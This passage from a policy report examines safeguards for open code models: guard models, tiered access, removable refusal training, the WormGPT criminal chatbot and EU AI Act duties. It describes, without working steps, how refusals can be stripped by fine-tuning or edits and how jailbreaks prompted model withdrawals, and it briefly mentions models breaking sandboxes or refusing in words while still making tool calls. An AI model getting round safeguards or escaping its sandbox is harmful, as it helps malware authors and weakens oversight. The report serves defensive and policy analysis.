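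Granite Guardian's list of risks covers violence, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and jailbreaking (manipulating a model into producing forbidden content), but it has no category for malicious code. Some requests for malware would probably fall under general harm or unethical behaviour, since the examples of unethical behaviour include a question about secretly copying someone's hard drive. Users can also define their own risks.

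The guard's training data is another reason for caution. In the first round of labelling, people judged 7,000 prompt-answer pairs. One of the three models that wrote the answers was an instruction-tuned Granite code model, but the prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Anthropic never asked its crowdworkers to test models on coding. A guard trained mainly on conversation may do much worse on an unfinished source file that starts with a comment about a keylogger. A company should test the guard on such files before relying on it.

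The table compares what these safeguards can do once the weights are public. It includes refusal training and filtered pretraining data for comparison.

| Safeguard | A person running downloaded weights | A company hosting a product |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | can ignore it | learns what to test |
| OpenRAIL-M licence | breaks a contract, if anyone finds out | must bind its customers too |
| Guard model | can leave it out | can block prompts and answers |
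| Refusal training | can remove it cheaply | gets refusals by default |
| Filtered pretraining data | has to teach the model the missing facts | gets a model that knows less |

### Building a product on a base model

A company that puts a base model into a product takes over the safety work that the model's developer skipped. What it needs depends on the product, but a coding assistant with a chat window would reasonably have:

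- safety examples in its instruction tuning, along with harmless requests that look harmful
- a guard model on prompts and answers, tested on code as well as conversation
- a scanner that checks generated code for security flaws and malware
- limits on the files and commands that the assistant can reach, since a model may refuse in words and still make the tool call
- a way to suspend customers who misuse it

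BigCode recommends the malware scan and holds developers responsible for secure coding practices. Its licence also requires the company to make clear to customers that a model wrote the code. An autocomplete product doesn't need the safety dialogues, but its users need the malware scanner just as much.

### Hosted models and tiered access

A company that keeps a model's weights private can give different versions to different people. Anthropic offers one underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2 and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2. In most Claude applications, Fable's safeguards send flagged cybersecurity queries to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams can apply for adjusted safeguards if these safeguards hinder their legitimate work.

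To watch for misuse, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also requires customers by default to let the company keep their data for 30 days, although some security customers are exempt for now. Keeping the data matters because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that look innocent. BigCode cannot monitor in this way how people use StarCoder on their own computers.

Safeguards on a hosted model can change after release, too. In mid-2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, it restored access with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Safeguards can also become less intrusive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking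 behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's protection is as strong as its predecessor's.

IBM can't do the same for its Granite code models. Although it has deprecated them, every existing copy still works exactly as before.

Tiered access creates problems for honest users. A student learning to find vulnerabilities may not qualify for approval, and a company may not want to send its source code to anyone. Both can run a base model on their own hardware without applying. Developers of open models can check people's identities before a download, but if the licence allows redistribution, anyone approved can legally share the model with people who were never checked.

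### Does skipping alignment add risk?

Some people argue that aligning an open model achieves little because anyone can undo it. The technical evidence for this is strong, because either Arditi and colleagues' edit or a short round of harmful fine-tuning can remove refusals with little compute. Once one person uploads the modified model, even an unskilled misuser only has to find it.

The opposing argument is that most people leave a model's default behaviour unchanged. Someone briefly curious about reading a flatmate's messages may give up after a refusal. A start-up may build a product on the model without adding safeguards, and its customers will never see the original model card.

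Both arguments can be right because they concern different people. If 100 people want a password stealer, 90 might be casual users who ask once, and 10 might be determined enough to find a version without refusals. An aligned model refuses 90% of the casual users, so 19 people get the program instead of 100. But if each casual user does one unit of harm and each determined user does 50, total harm falls by only 14%, from 590 units to 509. These numbers are invented, and the dispute is largely about the real ones.

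#### WormGPT

WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker advertised in 2023 for "all sorts of illegal stuff", is an early reported case of a base model being used in a product for criminals. The maker told the security news site Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. The security firm SlashNext, quoted by Security Affairs, also said that WormGPT was based on GPT-J. GPT-J is an open general-purpose base model with 6 billion parameters, not a code model.

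The case offers some support to both sides. The maker said that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" or from ChatGPT with jailbreaks, and attributed any advantage to its large dataset. If so, refusals in GPT-J would hardly have stopped the project. Someone able to assemble a large dataset and run a paid service could also have trained the refusals away.

Yet about 200 customers had reportedly paid for it, at €500 to €5,000 per licence. A reader commenting on the article wondered why anyone would buy it when a quick search would turn up a dozen free uncensored models. Convenience evidently mattered to people willing to pay for help with crime, so it may matter even more to casual misusers.

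The maker later blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, but still advertised that the service could write malware that antivirus software would miss. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate this. SlashNext's published test produced a persuasive phishing email, not a working virus. None of this shows how much damage customers did.

#### Threat reports and download counts

Threat reports by AI companies will tend to undercount misuse of open models, because a company can see suspicious requests to the models it hosts but not what someone types into a downloaded model. To help settle the dispute, a report would need to include the model's name, whether it had been trained to refuse, and how the attacker got past any refusals.

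Government tests of Kimi K3 show what someone could do by misusing a capable open model, but they don't measure how many people are doing so.

Download counts suggest that the older unaligned code models matter little today. In mid-2026, IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite code base model had 509 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face showed 325 for StarChat-β. The counts leave out copies already on people's computers and products built on the models. They also can't show how many users read the warning. (BigCode makes people accept its licence before they download StarCoder, but anyone who has ever installed software knows how carefully people read those.)

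The case for adding alignment is strongest for a model that the public will chat with, since its developer has to tune it on example answers anyway and can include refusals among them. Refusals trained in chat would probably do much less for a base model used only for autocomplete. In either case, the developer shouldn't expect refusals to stop a determined attacker who has the weights.

### What EU law requires

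The EU's AI Act doesn't require every released model to refuse harmful requests. Its rules for general-purpose AI models apply to "providers", meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download can count as placing it on the market, even if the developer is outside the EU.

#### Which code models count

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The guidelines treat code as text, so code models can qualify.

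A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Granite's 8-billion-parameter code model, trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³

which is above the threshold. The 3-billion-parameter version comes to about 0.8 × 10²³, just below it.

A model above the threshold is still not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a developer might argue this for a model that only completes code. The argument would be harder for IBM, which states in its model card that the Granite model can also explain code, translate it and write documentation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

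#### What the provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law's text as of July 2026, sets out four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

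Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model poses "systemic risk". To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission says this information must cover the model's limitations. Stating on the model card that the model has had no safety alignment may therefore help a developer qualify for the exemption, as well as warn users.

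The licence matters too. Apache 2.0 seems to fit easily. OpenRAIL-M is less certain, because the guidelines generally rule out restrictions on use but allow proportionate ones that prevent significant risks to safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on malware seems to qualify, but it is less clear that all 14 of the licence's restrictions do. One of them, for example, bars publishing text without saying that a machine wrote it. A developer who tries to prevent misuse with broad licence restrictions could therefore face more paperwork than one who allows any use.

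A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 46 times the estimate for the Granite model. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open models are not exempt. A developer could hardly release such a base model with a warning unless it also had other ways to reduce the risks.

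| Release | Documentation duties | Copyright policy and data summary | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and open general-purpose model | no | yes | no |
| General-purpose model that is paid for or has a restrictive licence | yes | yes | no |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk, open or closed | yes | yes | yes |

Most people who fine-tune someone else's model don't become providers under these rules. The European Commission sets the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model, and even above it, the duties cover only the modification. StarChat's brief tuning would be far below the threshold, as would an edit that takes little computation and removes a model's refusals. Other laws, including those against computer crime, still apply to whoever uses the edited model.

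The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Older models, such as StarCoder and the Granite code models, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model recalled. A recall can end official downloads, but it can't remove copies that people already have.
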